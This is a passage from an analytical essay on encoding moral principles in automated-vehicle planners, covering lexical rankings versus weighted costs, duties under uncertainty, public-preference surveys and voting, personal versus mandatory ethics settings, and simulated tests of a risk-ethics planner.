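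But the weights depend on the list of trajectories. Suppose the planner finds another trajectory that breaks only the cyclist's rule, by 0.0001. The ranking still requires VERGE, so the cyclist's weight now has to exceed 450. If the trajectory broke the rule by a tenth as much, the weight would have to exceed 4,500. If a trajectory can break the rule by any positive amount, no finite weight is large enough for every case.

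The example also shows why someone might prefer the weighted sum. Few people would more than double the passenger's risk, from 0.035 to 0.080, to reduce the cyclist's by 0.0001. A ranking requires this exchange because it gives the higher rule absolute priority, however much the passenger's risk increases.

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no function, weighted sum or otherwise, can represent a lexical ordering of two continuous quantities as a single real number. Suppose such a function F existed, and F(a, b) were the penalty for breaking the higher rule by a and the lower rule by b. For each value of a, F(a, 0) would have to be smaller than F(a, 1), which leaves a gap between them. The gaps for different values of a could not overlap, because any option with a smaller a must have a smaller penalty. Every gap contains a fraction, so each value of a would have its own fraction.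 But a numbered list can include every fraction but not every real number between 0 and 1, so there aren't enough fractions and F can't exist.

A planner can still use a ranking, because software can compare options one rule at a time without calculating an overall cost, and a computer stores only finitely many numbers. But Debreu's result does mean that a ranking is a different kind of instruction from a cost function. *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) therefore proposes a single cost function that only approaches the ranking in the limit.

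A planner may not need the whole ranking, however, if it only has to find the best option in one situation. Suppose a vehicle should pass a cyclist with at least 1.5 metres of clearance, and each metre it moves over adds a penalty of 1. If the penalty for missing clearance is a weight w multiplied by the missing metres, any w above 1 makes the vehicle leave exactly 1.5 metres. If the engineers square the missing clearance first, the vehicle always falls short by 1/(2w) metres, which is 5 centimetres with a weight of 10 and half a centimetre with a weight of 100. This happens because a squared penalty is nearly flat close to zero, so closing the last small gap would reduce it by less than the extra movement would add.

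Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, prove a general version of this for convex problems, in which any mixture of two allowed solutions is also allowed. The team, from Daimler Truck's subsidiary Torc Robotics, tested a research prototype only in simulation. Its rules had three ranks: safety, law and comfort. Applying the ranking exactly meant solving four problems in every cycle, one for each rank and a last one for performance, which here meant keeping to the desired speed.

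They also calculated which weights would give the same result as the ranking. Engineers commonly use ratios such as 100 to 10 to 1, but in nine of the eleven scenario types with usable weights, the calculated weights were nearly equal or about 2 to 1 to 1. In two types, the comfort weight had to be at least about 89, while the usual setting gave it 10. Large gaps between the ranks didn't help there, because comfort still had to outweigh performance.

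The weights also had to change during every episode, because no single set matched the ranking at all the sampled moments. In one episode that Hajieghrary and colleagues sampled every 0.1 seconds, the weights calculated for one moment still worked at the next in only 9 of 82 cases. Most of the failures occurred because different rules had started to bind. An engineer who tunes a weighted sum to match a ranking in one test therefore has little reason to expect the match to last.

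### Absolute duties under uncertainty

A constraint excludes options as a duty forbids acts, but a planner works with probabilities. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith ask what an absolute prohibition requires of someone who doesn't know whether an act would break it.

One answer is that the person must not take any chance, which amounts to an infinite penalty in a cost function. Dietrich and Weisswange's objection to infinite costs applies to the running example, where all three trajectories endanger the cyclist and therefore look equally bad. The problem also arises when a vehicle overtakes a cyclist on a clear road, because the probability of hitting them is never quite zero and an infinite penalty multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. Ranking the probability of a violation above everything else distinguishes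 between the options, but the vehicle would then accept any delay to make a collision slightly less likely.

A finite penalty avoids paralysis, but enough benefit can outweigh it. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, make this objection to a system that scores how far each option respects or violates duties such as beneficence and autonomy. They imagine a company that gives false evidence to send an innocent manager to prison because this will raise its share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point, the violation of the manager's autonomy has to score −10,001 to outweigh their gains. With a single shareholder, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the manager's autonomy should matter so much more when more people stand to gain.

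The remaining answer is to set a threshold and forbid an act only if it is likely enough to break the duty. Jackson and Smith test this with a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Someone can stop the skier only by shooting, and can't be sure whether the skier means to kill. Suppose the theory permits the shot if the chance that the skier is innocent is at most 5 per cent. If there are two such skiers on different slopes, each with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, the theory permits each shot. But the chance of killing at least one innocent person is about 7.8 per cent, so the theory forbids taking both shots.

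A maximum acceptable risk has the same problem. If the limit is 0.035, two separate manoeuvres that each give someone a risk of 0.030 both pass, but together they give a risk of about 0.059. A much lower limit doesn't solve this, because a risk of 0.0001 every two seconds adds up to about 16 per cent over an hour if the risks are independent.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply to Jackson and Smith that duties protect individuals. They argue that each person has a separate claim, so nobody should add up the chances of wronging different people. This view fits a limit on each person's risk, and it answers the case of two skiers well. It helps less when the same person faces the risk repeatedly, such as a cyclist who meets automated vehicles every morning. That person has a complaint about the total risk, which a limit on a single trajectory doesn't account for. A risk budget for each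 person over a longer period would, but the vehicle would have to recognise and remember people, and most people would probably object to that.

### Doing, allowing and intending

Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it. Gerdes and Thornton's rules reflect a version of this view, since they make the vehicle responsible for not starting a collision but not for preventing harm in general. The vehicle would not have to sacrifice itself in a crash it could stay out of. Gerdes and Thornton acknowledge that the vehicle might avoid one collision in a way that makes another unavoidable for other vehicles, and suggest handling this with communication between vehicles and suitable constraints.

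To apply the distinction, a planner needs a baseline, an assumption about what would happen to each person if the vehicle didn't intervene. A moving vehicle can't do nothing, as a bystander in a philosophical thought experiment can, because keeping its course and speed is also a way of driving into someone. In the running example, if the engineers choose HOLD as the baseline, in which the vehicle keeps its speed and the passenger's risk is 0.14, VERGE counts as rescuing the passenger because it reduces that risk to 0.080. If they choose BRAKE, where the passenger's risk is 0.010, the same trajectory counts as endangering the passenger.

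Fault is easier to encode, but a crash can be something the vehicle did without being its fault. In the nuTonomy experiment, the automated vehicle drove into the car that was on the wrong side of the road, so it was not to blame for the crash.

Intention is harder to express in a cost function. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a harm that one foresees but wrong to cause the same harm as a means to an end. For example, a vehicle heading for a crowd with failed brakes could turn into a side street, where it will hit one person, or steer into a person on a heavy cargo bike because the impact will stop it. The cost function gives both options the same cost if the injuries and probabilities are the same. Censi and colleagues deliberately define their rules over what people can observe from outside, not over an agent's internal states, so outcomes that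 look alike get the same score.

Engineers could test for this difference by removing the person from the planner's model and running it again. The side street would then look like an even better option. Steering towards where the cargo bike had been would no longer stop the vehicle, which shows that this plan depended on hitting the rider. The test works even if the planner has no beliefs or wishes, but it requires comparing what the planner would do in two situations. A penalty assigned to one trajectory at a time can't provide that comparison.

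### Rewriting duties as a ranking of outcomes

Some philosophers think that a ranking of outcomes can represent duties. James Dreier, in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), and Douglas Portmore, in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), defend a method called consequentialising, which counts whatever makes an act right or wrong under a theory as part of the outcome. If a theory forbids lying, an outcome in which the agent has lied ranks below a similar one in which the agent hasn't. The act that the theory requires then produces the best-ranked outcome.

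Some duties need a ranking of outcomes that differs from one agent to another. If a person must not kill one innocent stranger even to stop someone else from killing two, their ranking has to treat "I kill one" as worse than "someone else kills two". The liability rule in the nuTonomy rulebook works this way, since it treats a collision as worse when the planner's own vehicle is at fault.

In *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025), a language model drafts rules from a principle such as beneficence. A user then edits the rules and rates the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5. The system turns the edited rules and ratings into costs on actions, even when a rule is written as a duty, and an ordinary planner adds up these costs.

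Campbell Brown argues in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that the method has limits. He breaks consequentialism into three conditions and describes theories that fail each of them. The first condition requires the ranking to be the same for every agent. Dreier and Portmore don't accept it because their method relies on rankings that differ between agents.

The second condition is that every situation must have at least one option that isn't wrong. Some option always gets the best score, so a planner can still choose when, under a moral theory, anything the vehicle does would be wrong. But its choice can't show that the chosen act was also wrong. An engineer could record the broken rule separately, which might help investigators or the injured person.

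The third condition, roughly, requires a theory's verdicts to fit one ranking even when the available options change. The normalised sum from the running example fails this condition. Adding HOLD, which nobody would choose, moved VERGE from last place to first, and no fixed ranking of the outcomes could produce both results.

Even a theory that meets all three conditions may not give engineers a usable cost function, because consequentialising produces a ranking, and Debreu's result shows that some rankings cannot be represented by a numerical function. Where a suitable function does exist, it reproduces the theory's verdicts but not necessarily its reasons. For example, one person may keep a promise because they owe it to someone, and another may keep it to avoid a badly ranked outcome. This difference may not matter to an engineer who only wants the right trajectory, but someone who asks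 why the vehicle hit them may be entitled to more than a description of where the outcome ranked.

Hooker and Kim base duty on those reasons. They describe an action as a plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this", and require that the agent can rationally believe the reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. An ambulance driver who uses the siren to reach a meeting on time fails this test. If all ambulance drivers did so whenever punctuality was important, the city would start to monitor them and nobody could get away with it. Describing the plan more narrowly, as one for meetings with the boss in heavy traffic, would not make it pass, because the plan has to state the driver's actual reasons in their most general form.

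A second principle forbids plans that interfere with other people's coherent plans, for example through coercion or injury, unless those people have given informed consent. Hooker and Kim then restate utilitarianism as a duty to choose, among the acts that pass both tests, one that the agent can rationally believe will do the most good. This resembles a planner that minimises a cost function subject to constraints, except that the tests apply to reasons instead of trajectories.

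In Hooker and Kim's account, the programmer is the moral agent, not the machine, so the tests apply to the programmer's rules. Suppose an engineer programs a vehicle to push into queues because other drivers will brake to avoid a crash. Each manoeuvre might carry a very low risk and stay within any limit in the planner. But if every vehicle did the same, drivers could no longer count on others to give way, so the engineer's reason would no longer hold. Scoring each trajectory separately would not reveal this problem.

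The approach is less helpful in the running example. On Hooker and Kim's definition, a plan violates autonomy only if the agent could not rationally deny that it interferes with other people's plans. An engineer who writes a rule that gives the oncoming driver a 3 per cent chance of serious injury can rationally believe the driver will be unharmed, but not if the chance is 99 per cent. The rule becomes a violation somewhere in between, so the theory needs a probability threshold of the kind Jackson and Smith criticise.

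## Where the weights come from

Every encoding described so far needs numbers or rankings that can't be measured on the road, such as how much a cyclist's injury counts or how high a limit on risk should be. In the running example, a higher weight on the cyclist's risk switched the planner from BRAKE to VERGE, so whoever sets that weight decides whether the cyclist or the passenger faces the greater danger. Designers, officials or each vehicle's user can set it, or researchers can estimate it from many people's judgments.

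### Designers and officials

Designers chose the weights in most of the planners discussed so far. Poszler (2024), who co-wrote the article on the Munich planner, points out in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* that companies have to program such decisions in advance. Because engineers have months to set a weight, rather than the fraction of a second a driver has to swerve, it is fair to expect them to give reasons for their choice.

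Engineers know how a weight behaves in a planner, but they can't determine from that alone which weight is right. Making the weights equal doesn't solve this, because one principle can still dominate. Manufacturers may also have an incentive to favor passengers, who are their customers, over the cyclists their vehicles meet.

Officials don't sell vehicles, and voters can remove the politicians who appoint them. So far, though, officials have mostly offered principles. The German ethics commission and the European expert group say what a planner should respect, but neither says whether a cyclist's risk should count once, twice or three times. Road authorities are used to setting such figures, and many put a monetary value on preventing a death when they decide which junctions to rebuild. That value is usually the same for every death prevented, which fits the Bayes principle, but it doesn't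 determine how to divide a given amount of risk between people.

### The Moral Machine and a vote among models

The best-known attempt to ask the public is the Moral Machine, a website run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It asked visitors which of two groups a vehicle with failed brakes should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. According to *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, a later review, most people preferred to protect humans, to save more lives and to protect the young. MIT News reports that most would also spare law-abiding people over jaywalkers. The preferences fell into three clusters of countries, so a worldwide average would be inaccurate for some countries.

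Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned the website's data into a decision procedure. They used about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors. Each outcome becomes a list x of 23 features, such as the number of people of each type and whether they are crossing legally. Each voter gets a list of weights, β, and the outcome's score for that voter is β·x, the weighted sum of its features. The probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

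P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 84 per cent. Noothigattu and colleagues choose the weights that best fit each voter's answers, then average them over all voters. In an emergency, the vehicle takes the outcome with the highest score under the averaged weights. It does this only if every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do.

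They also prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once there is a single averaged model. Any rule that treats the options alike, and never penalises one for gaining support, accepts the outcome with the highest score. This removes a long-standing dispute over voting rules, but only because averaging has already replaced the voters' different views with one.

With two options, the averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models in 98.2 per cent of 3,000 test cases. With ten options, the figure was 95.1 per cent. These results measure how much accuracy the averaging loses. They don't measure how well either method matches the voters' own choices, because both methods rely on the fitted models. Each person's model has 23 weights, estimated from only about 14 answers. In a simulation with only ten weights per voter, models fitted to 30 answers per voter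 picked the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time, and models fitted to 100 answers did so 92.4 per cent of the time.

Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Visitors may have known little about the dilemmas or answered in a hurry. The features include gender and profession, which many people would exclude. They also leave out probabilities and degrees of harm, which a planner needs.

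### An ethical goal function from 89 participants

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) add degrees of injury in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. They use "ethical goal function" to mean a utility function whose weights come from people's choices. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus and excluded two after checks on attention and consistency. Most participants were students, 80 per cent were between 18 and 24, and only 8 per cent travelled mainly by car.

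Each participant answered 24 questions drawn from a set of 30. Each question described two possible actions by a vehicle, and participants could pick one or neither. The descriptions varied six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, how responsible the injured person was for the danger, how much of a full life that person had lived, legality, and environmental harm. How much of a full life a person has lived is in effect their age, which the German rules forbid a vehicle to use.

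The resulting function works in two stages. It first sorts options into low harm (no injury or a minor one) and high harm (severe injury or death), and always prefers the low-harm option. If both options are in the same group, it compares them with a multinomial logit model, a standard tool for estimating preferences from choices. There is one set of coefficients for low-harm cases and another for high-harm cases. An option's utility, V, is the sum of the coefficients for its attribute levels, and the model turns utilities into probabilities:

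P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

With more than two options, the denominator has one term for each. These are the coefficients that Gros and colleagues report for high-harm cases:

| Attribute | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | severe injury 0.45; death −0.70 |
| Psychological harm | moderate distress −0.99; severe trauma −1.54 |
| Injured person's responsibility | full 0; partial −1.40; none −1.89; victim of external factors −1.47 |
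| Life already lived | full 0; close to full −0.33; partial −1.77; minimal −1.30 |
| Legality | legal 0; minor infraction −1.71; moderate −1.24; severe −1.87 |
| Environmental harm | minimal 0; low 0.49; moderate −0.41; high −0.60 |

Only the gaps between levels of the same attribute affect a comparison, so the positive coefficient for severe injury doesn't mean that participants liked severe injuries. The gap between a severe injury and a death is about 1.15, compared with 1.87 between a lawful action and a severe violation.

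Suppose one action causes a severe injury and severely violates the law, while another causes a death but is lawful, and everything else is equal. The first has a utility of 0.455 − 1.87 = −1.415, and the second has a utility of −0.697. The probability of choosing the second is 1 / (1 + e^−0.718), or about 0.67. The model therefore predicts that about two-thirds of participants would choose the lawful action, which causes a death. A vehicle that maximised this utility function would always choose it.

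This is hard to reconcile with what participants said. All of them thought a vehicle should always take physical harm into account. Only 13 per cent said the same of legality, and 21 per cent thought a vehicle should never consider it. Participants' choices might reflect a respect for law that they don't admit to, but the estimates are too fragile to establish that.

All 837 choices in high-harm cases came from just 12 questions. The six attributes have 14 independent gaps between levels, so choices between the two actions in 12 questions can't determine them all. The rest of the information has to come from the few answers where somebody picked neither action. Gros and colleagues also found 13 pairs of coefficients with correlations stronger than 0.8, so the data could barely separate their effects. This shows in the table, where a minor infraction has a larger penalty than a moderate one.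 A planner that used these numbers would commit a moderate infraction to avoid a minor one.

To reduce the correlations, Gros and colleagues dropped or merged several coefficients, including the one for moderate infractions, and kept about 14 in each model. They fitted these smaller models to four-fifths of the data and predicted the remaining fifth, repeating the process five times. On average, the models correctly predicted 63.8 per cent of choices between the two actions, with a range from 57.5 to 66.6 per cent. These results are for the smaller models, so they don't show how well the coefficients in the table predict choices.

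Random guessing would be right half the time, but a more useful comparison is how much participants agreed with each other. Gros and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and got 0.29. If participants picked the first and second action about equally often overall, two people who answered the same question gave the same answer just under 65 per cent of the time. A model with one set of weights makes the same prediction for everyone, so under these assumptions it could never be right more than about 77 per cent of the time. Much of the error therefore comes from real disagreement between participants, which better statistics won't remove. Gros and colleagues suggest looking for subgroups with their own goal functions, but someone would still have to decide which subgroup's function the vehicle uses.

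Gros and colleagues did not estimate the first stage from participants' answers. Participants never compared a low-harm action with a high-harm one, because the researchers expected physical harm to decide every such question, which would have taught them nothing about the other attributes. Physical harm had dominated the answers in a pilot study with ten people. The design was sensible, but it means that the researchers imposed the most important rule. The rule is a lexical ordering, so no combination of law-breaking, trauma and environmental damage can outweigh the step from a minor injury to a severe one.

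The function also can't decide the running example. Each trajectory gives the cyclist a small chance of serious injury and a large chance of none. The coefficients for those two results come from separate models with separate scales, so they can't be averaged. Participants asked for the scenarios to include uncertainty, and Gros and colleagues reply that a vehicle would allow for it when it estimates the attributes. But estimating a chance at 5 per cent doesn't determine how much that chance should count, and nobody asked the participants about that.

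### Learning a reward from two raters

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the list of attributes and uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers also use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of behaviours, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a policy learns to act in ways that the reward model scores highly. The reward model uses the same logistic formula as Gros and colleagues, with a learned score R in place of V.

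Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios in which braking can't prevent a collision and the policy has to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers in a format that matches the driving simulator CARLA, but they didn't run the scenarios there. Two raters with no training in ethics supplied the comparisons. The learned reward had a weight of 0.7, and a fixed reward for basic safety had the other 0.3.

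They then compared the policy's actions with what they took utilitarianism to require. The policy that learned from feedback agreed in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). When they removed the feedback and trained on a reward taken directly from the scenarios, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. The two figures are not quite comparable. No whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3 per cent, so the peak probably comes from the training curve instead of the test.

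Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most lives, and that the policy learned this accurately. They insist that the result isn't a failure of the model. But in a chart caption, they describe the reward model as overfitting to noise in the raters' preferences, which means learning accidents of the training data that don't hold for new cases. If so, the policy's behaviour is weak evidence of what the raters valued.

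The errors fit overfitting better than self-sacrifice. The policy sometimes swerved right but never left, although swerving left was correct in 100 of the 200 scenarios. A rater who disliked intervening would have had the same reason to reject both swerves, and a preference for self-sacrifice would explain the difference only if the scenarios happened to put the danger to passengers on one side. A policy that never swerves left can agree with at most half the labels, so a score of 42.5 per cent suggests that it got most of the other cases right.

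Another problem is that the labels are based only on minimising pedestrian casualties, without counting passengers. An action that kills the passenger to save a pedestrian is therefore labelled correct, and it's unclear why raters who favoured self-sacrifice would move the policy away from such labels. Counting how often the raters' own choices matched the labels would be a direct check, but Mbrice and colleagues don't report this figure. They do accept that the finding concerns two particular people and may not hold for anyone else.

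The study also includes a version labelled Kantian, in which the correct action is always to stay on course. The policy learned this easily, which Mbrice and colleagues treat only as a check that the training works. The label misdescribes Kant, whose principle forbids treating people merely as a means. A vehicle that swerves around one person and hits another hasn't used the second person to achieve anything, and staying on course into a crowd when a side road is empty shows no special respect for anyone. Hooker and Kim's account of duty suggests that a Kantian test would examine the reasons for a manoeuvre, which its direction doesn't reveal.

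### Combining conflicting judgments

A larger group of raters would reduce the noise but not the disagreement. In the running example, suppose a third of the voters follow each of the three Munich principles. Those who follow the Bayes principle find CROSS and VERGE tied, and they prefer VERGE because it puts no new person in danger.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | BRAKE | VERGE | CROSS |
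| Equality | CROSS | BRAKE | VERGE |
| Maximin | VERGE | CROSS | BRAKE |

Two of the three groups prefer BRAKE to VERGE, two prefer VERGE to CROSS, and two prefer CROSS to BRAKE. Majority voting therefore can't pick a winner, because whichever trajectory the vehicle takes, most voters would have preferred a particular alternative. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of plausible conditions, one of which is that no single person always gets their way.

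Noothigattu and colleagues avoid the circle by averaging scores instead of counting rankings. Scores carry more information, but averaging them assumes that one point means the same for every voter. In their model, voters whose answers follow a consistent pattern get larger weights than those who waver. This gives consistent voters more influence on the average, which few people would choose to do.

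Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine how averaging people's weights affects a minority. They consider two groups, each with a set of weights its members agree on, and treat each set as a vector. The vehicle uses the average of the two vectors. The wider the angle between the groups' vectors, the more often the groups disagree about which outcome is better.

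If a minority makes up 30 per cent of the population and the arrows are at a right angle, the formula gives it about 26 per cent of the disputed cases. At 150 degrees, where the groups disagree much more, it wins only about 13 per cent. Averaging therefore gives a minority less than its proportional share, and the shortfall grows as its views move further from the majority's.

The results are worse if people answer strategically. A minority can exaggerate its position to pull the average towards itself, but Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always shift its own answers to cancel the effect. In any equilibrium, where neither group can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every disputed case. If the groups are nearly opposed and close in size, there is no equilibrium of this simple kind. Visitors to a website have little reason to answer strategically, but motoring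 and cycling organisations would have good reason to if the answers were going to control real vehicles.

Feffer and colleagues also consider other methods. Taking the median of each weight discourages individuals from exaggerating, but in their two-group setting the majority always wins, even when everybody is honest. Picking one voter at random and using that person's weights gives the minority its exact share and removes any reason to lie, but a single stranger's opinions would then control a decision about life and death. A fleet could soften this by drawing a new voter for each emergency, so that over time each view prevailed in proportion to its support. Two people in identical situations would then get different treatment for no reason anyone could give them. Feffer and colleagues conclude that no voting rule will reconcile conflicting values, and they recommend discussion between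 the affected groups alongside any vote.

### From preference to justification

Even a perfect summary of people's preferences wouldn't settle whether a vehicle should act on them. The argument for doing so is that philosophers haven't agreed on the right principle, and a vehicle needs some setting in the meantime. That setting exposes everyone to risk, so everyone has a claim to a say in it, and surveys are a practical way to collect their views. Noothigattu and colleagues rely on this kind of argument when they propose to automate ethical decisions without first settling which principles are true.

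The argument could mean that people's judgments are evidence of what is right, just as many independent guesses about the weight of an ox average out close to the truth. It could also mean that the result is legitimate because people produced it through a fair procedure, whether or not it is right.

On the first reading, the judgments have to be independent and better than chance. Averaging cancels random errors, as Noothigattu and colleagues expect for much of the noise in hurried answers, but it doesn't remove a bias that most people share. Psychologists have found such biases in this area, including a tendency to judge harm from action more severely than equal harm from inaction. People disagree about whether this tendency is a mistake or a moral insight, and more survey data can't settle the question.

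On the second reading, a survey has to resemble a fair vote. Voters in a referendum know that the result will bind them, and they have usually heard arguments on both sides. Moral Machine respondents chose to visit a website and answered hypothetical questions. *A Study of Common Principles* cites the philosopher Hubert Etienne's objection that the Moral Machine doesn't represent the general view of society. A representative sample would answer that objection, but not the complaint that people responded without deliberation. A project to allocate donated food, described by Noothigattu and colleagues, came closer to a fair vote. It surveyed a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom answered as many as 100 questions. Its models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy.

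A fair vote can still produce an unjust result. Most people in a city might prefer vehicles that shift risk onto its few cyclists, but even a large majority wouldn't make that acceptable. Defenders of voting reply that law and basic rights come first, and that votes decide only what law and rights leave open. Noothigattu and colleagues design their system this way. This is a good reply, but it means that some of the most important limits need a justification other than votes.

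It can also be unclear which of a person's views a survey should record. In the study by Gros and colleagues, age affected the choices of some participants who doubted whether a vehicle should consider age at all. A choice model records only the choices. A person who notices such a conflict might keep the choice and give up the principle, or decide that the choice was a prejudice. Their considered view would be the one they held after this reflection, and a questionnaire can't capture it if it ends before they have reflected.

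Fitted weights are also easy to misread as values. Noothigattu and colleagues make this point about a study of kidney donation. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 per cent of the time, all else being equal, they may all think the young patient should have a slight advantage, not that the young patient is worth nine times as much. The frequency of a choice reflects both how strong a preference is and how many people share it, but a planner's weights should reflect only its strength.

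A more modest use of public judgment avoids some of these problems. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a method, favoured by some researchers, that combines ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgment. Surveys might show which considerations people think relevant and where they disagree, and experts would then have to explain any departure from widely held views. The experts still make the final decision, as with the first source of weights, but they now have a duty to answer to the public.

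### Personal and mandatory settings

If each user sets the weights, people who disagree don't have to settle on a single answer. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor propose a control that lets passengers choose how much their own safety counts against other people's, from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. The manufacturer would only have to carry out the choice, and an identifiable person would be responsible for the setting.

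For the running example, let k be the weight on the passenger's risk and 1 − k the weight on everyone else's. The weighted risk is 0.010k + 0.040(1 − k) for BRAKE and 0.080k + 0.010(1 − k) for VERGE, so the vehicle brakes if k is above 0.3 and takes VERGE if k is below 0.3. It never chooses CROSS, which is worse than BRAKE both for the passenger and for the others as a group. The impartial and egoistic settings therefore both lead to BRAKE, and only a markedly altruistic passenger's setting leads to VERGE.

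In other emergencies, the selfish choice differs from the impartial one. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller use such situations to argue for one setting for everybody in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017). They argue that personal settings would probably lead to a prisoner's dilemma, as in the earlier helmet example. Suppose that a vehicle can stay on course, with a risk of 0.02 to its passenger and 0.10 to a person outside, or swerve, with a risk of 0.06 to the passenger and 0.01 to the person outside. A selfish vehicle stays on course, while an impartial one swerves. Suppose also that two people each face this emergency twice, once as a passenger and once as the person outside the other's vehicle. Each cell in the table gives the sum of one person's two risks.

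| | Other person's vehicle is selfish | Other person's vehicle is impartial |
|---|---|---|
| Own vehicle is selfish | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Own vehicle is impartial | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Each of two people is safer with a selfish setting, whatever the other chooses. But if both choose it, each has a total risk of 0.12, compared with 0.07 if an impartial setting were mandatory. Both therefore have a selfish reason to accept the mandate.

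Evidence about people's preferences supports the worry. *A Study of Common Principles* reports the finding by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues that most people would rather buy a vehicle that puts its occupants first, even though people tend to approve of impartial vehicles. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* likewise expects people's preferences for their own vehicles to be more self-serving than what they advocate for everyone. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone can without hypocrisy want a rule that binds everybody and still refuse to be the only one who follows it.

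The argument works less well for people who don't take both roles. With these numbers, the mandatory setting benefits anyone who is the passenger in less than about 69 per cent of the emergencies they face. Someone who goes everywhere by car could exceed that figure, and would then be safer if every vehicle were selfish. Gogoll and Müller's appeal to self-interest gives that person no reason to accept the mandatory setting. The reason would have to be fairness to people outside the car, who bear the risk without having chosen the setting.

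That point counts heavily against a completely free choice. Being free to risk their own safety doesn't entitle people to choose an egoistic setting, which endangers others. Even an altruistic setting can affect people who had no say, such as the owner's children or a guest in the back seat. A regulator could set a maximum for the passenger's weight and let adults travelling alone choose a lower one, since they would be sacrificing only their own safety. The regulator would still have to choose the maximum, and most passengers would probably leave the control there, so the regulator's number would apply in most cases.

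## What happened when the principles were run in simulated traffic

People who set the weights can't tell from the formulas alone how a vehicle will drive, because a working planner chooses among hundreds of trajectories several times a second and relies on a forecast that may be wrong. Researchers have therefore run such planners in simulated traffic, where they can repeat a situation under different settings without endangering anyone.

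### The parts of a simulated test

A test begins with scenarios, each of which specifies a stretch of road, the vehicle's starting position, speed and destination, and the other road users. Researchers can take scenarios from recordings of real traffic, which are realistic but contain few dangerous moments, or write them by hand. Scenarios written by hand can include as much danger as the researchers want, but the researchers also decide which kinds of danger the planner faces.

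The simulation needs rules for how other road users move. They can follow fixed paths whatever the automated vehicle does (non-reactive traffic), or brake, give way or swerve in response to it (reactive traffic).

The researchers also need a comparison planner, usually the same planner without its moral terms or with only a term for the vehicle's own risk. They need an outcome measure, such as the number of collisions, the harm collisions cause, the smallest gap to a pedestrian or the length of the journey.

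A badly chosen measure can decide the result in advance. In the running example, the Bayes principle selects BRAKE, equality selects CROSS and maximin selects VERGE. The Bayes principle scores best if researchers measure average risk, equality if they measure differences in risk, and maximin if they measure the greatest harm. Such a test is a useful check that the software minimises what its engineers programmed it to minimise, but it is not evidence for the principle.

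### The Munich planner in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues ran three planners in each of 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing planners. The scenarios cover motorways, country roads and towns in the United States, Europe and China. The ethical planner gave equal weight to the Bayes, equality and maximin principles, the selfish planner minimised only the automated vehicle's risk, and the standard planner ignored risk.

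Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so Geisslinger and colleagues compared the hundred highest values for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners both took account of risk, and both lowered it for every group compared with the standard planner. The automated vehicle faced similar risks with either one, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much lower risks with the ethical planner. The researchers conclude that the ethical planner shifts some risk from vulnerable road users to the automated vehicle, and that those road users gain more than the vehicle loses.

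This result suggests that an impartial vehicle need not sacrifice its passengers, but it rests on the planner's own risk estimates. Geisslinger and colleagues also added up the harm from the collisions that occurred in the simulation, and by this measure the ethical and selfish planners did similar harm to people outside the vehicle. They attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents, and they think the accidents essentially confirm the other result. That seems generous, because if the estimated risk to pedestrians falls but the simulated harm to people outside the vehicle barely changes, the planner may have lowered its estimate without making them safer.

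Such a comparison may involve few accidents. In Wei and Wang's later test, the total harm to vulnerable road users differed by only 0.34 between the two planners. One person can add up to 1 to the total, so a single additional collision could account for the whole difference.

The comparison also doesn't show which part of the ethical planner produced the improvement. A planner with only the Bayes term would also count a cyclist's risk, and it might have done as well. Researchers would have to remove one term at a time to find out. They would also have to check whether the planners put the same combined weight on risk. If the ethical planner's was higher, it may simply have driven more slowly, which protects pedestrians under any principle. Tuning the planners to the same average journey time would separate the effect of the principles from the effect of lower speed.

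### A driving agent trained on the same principles

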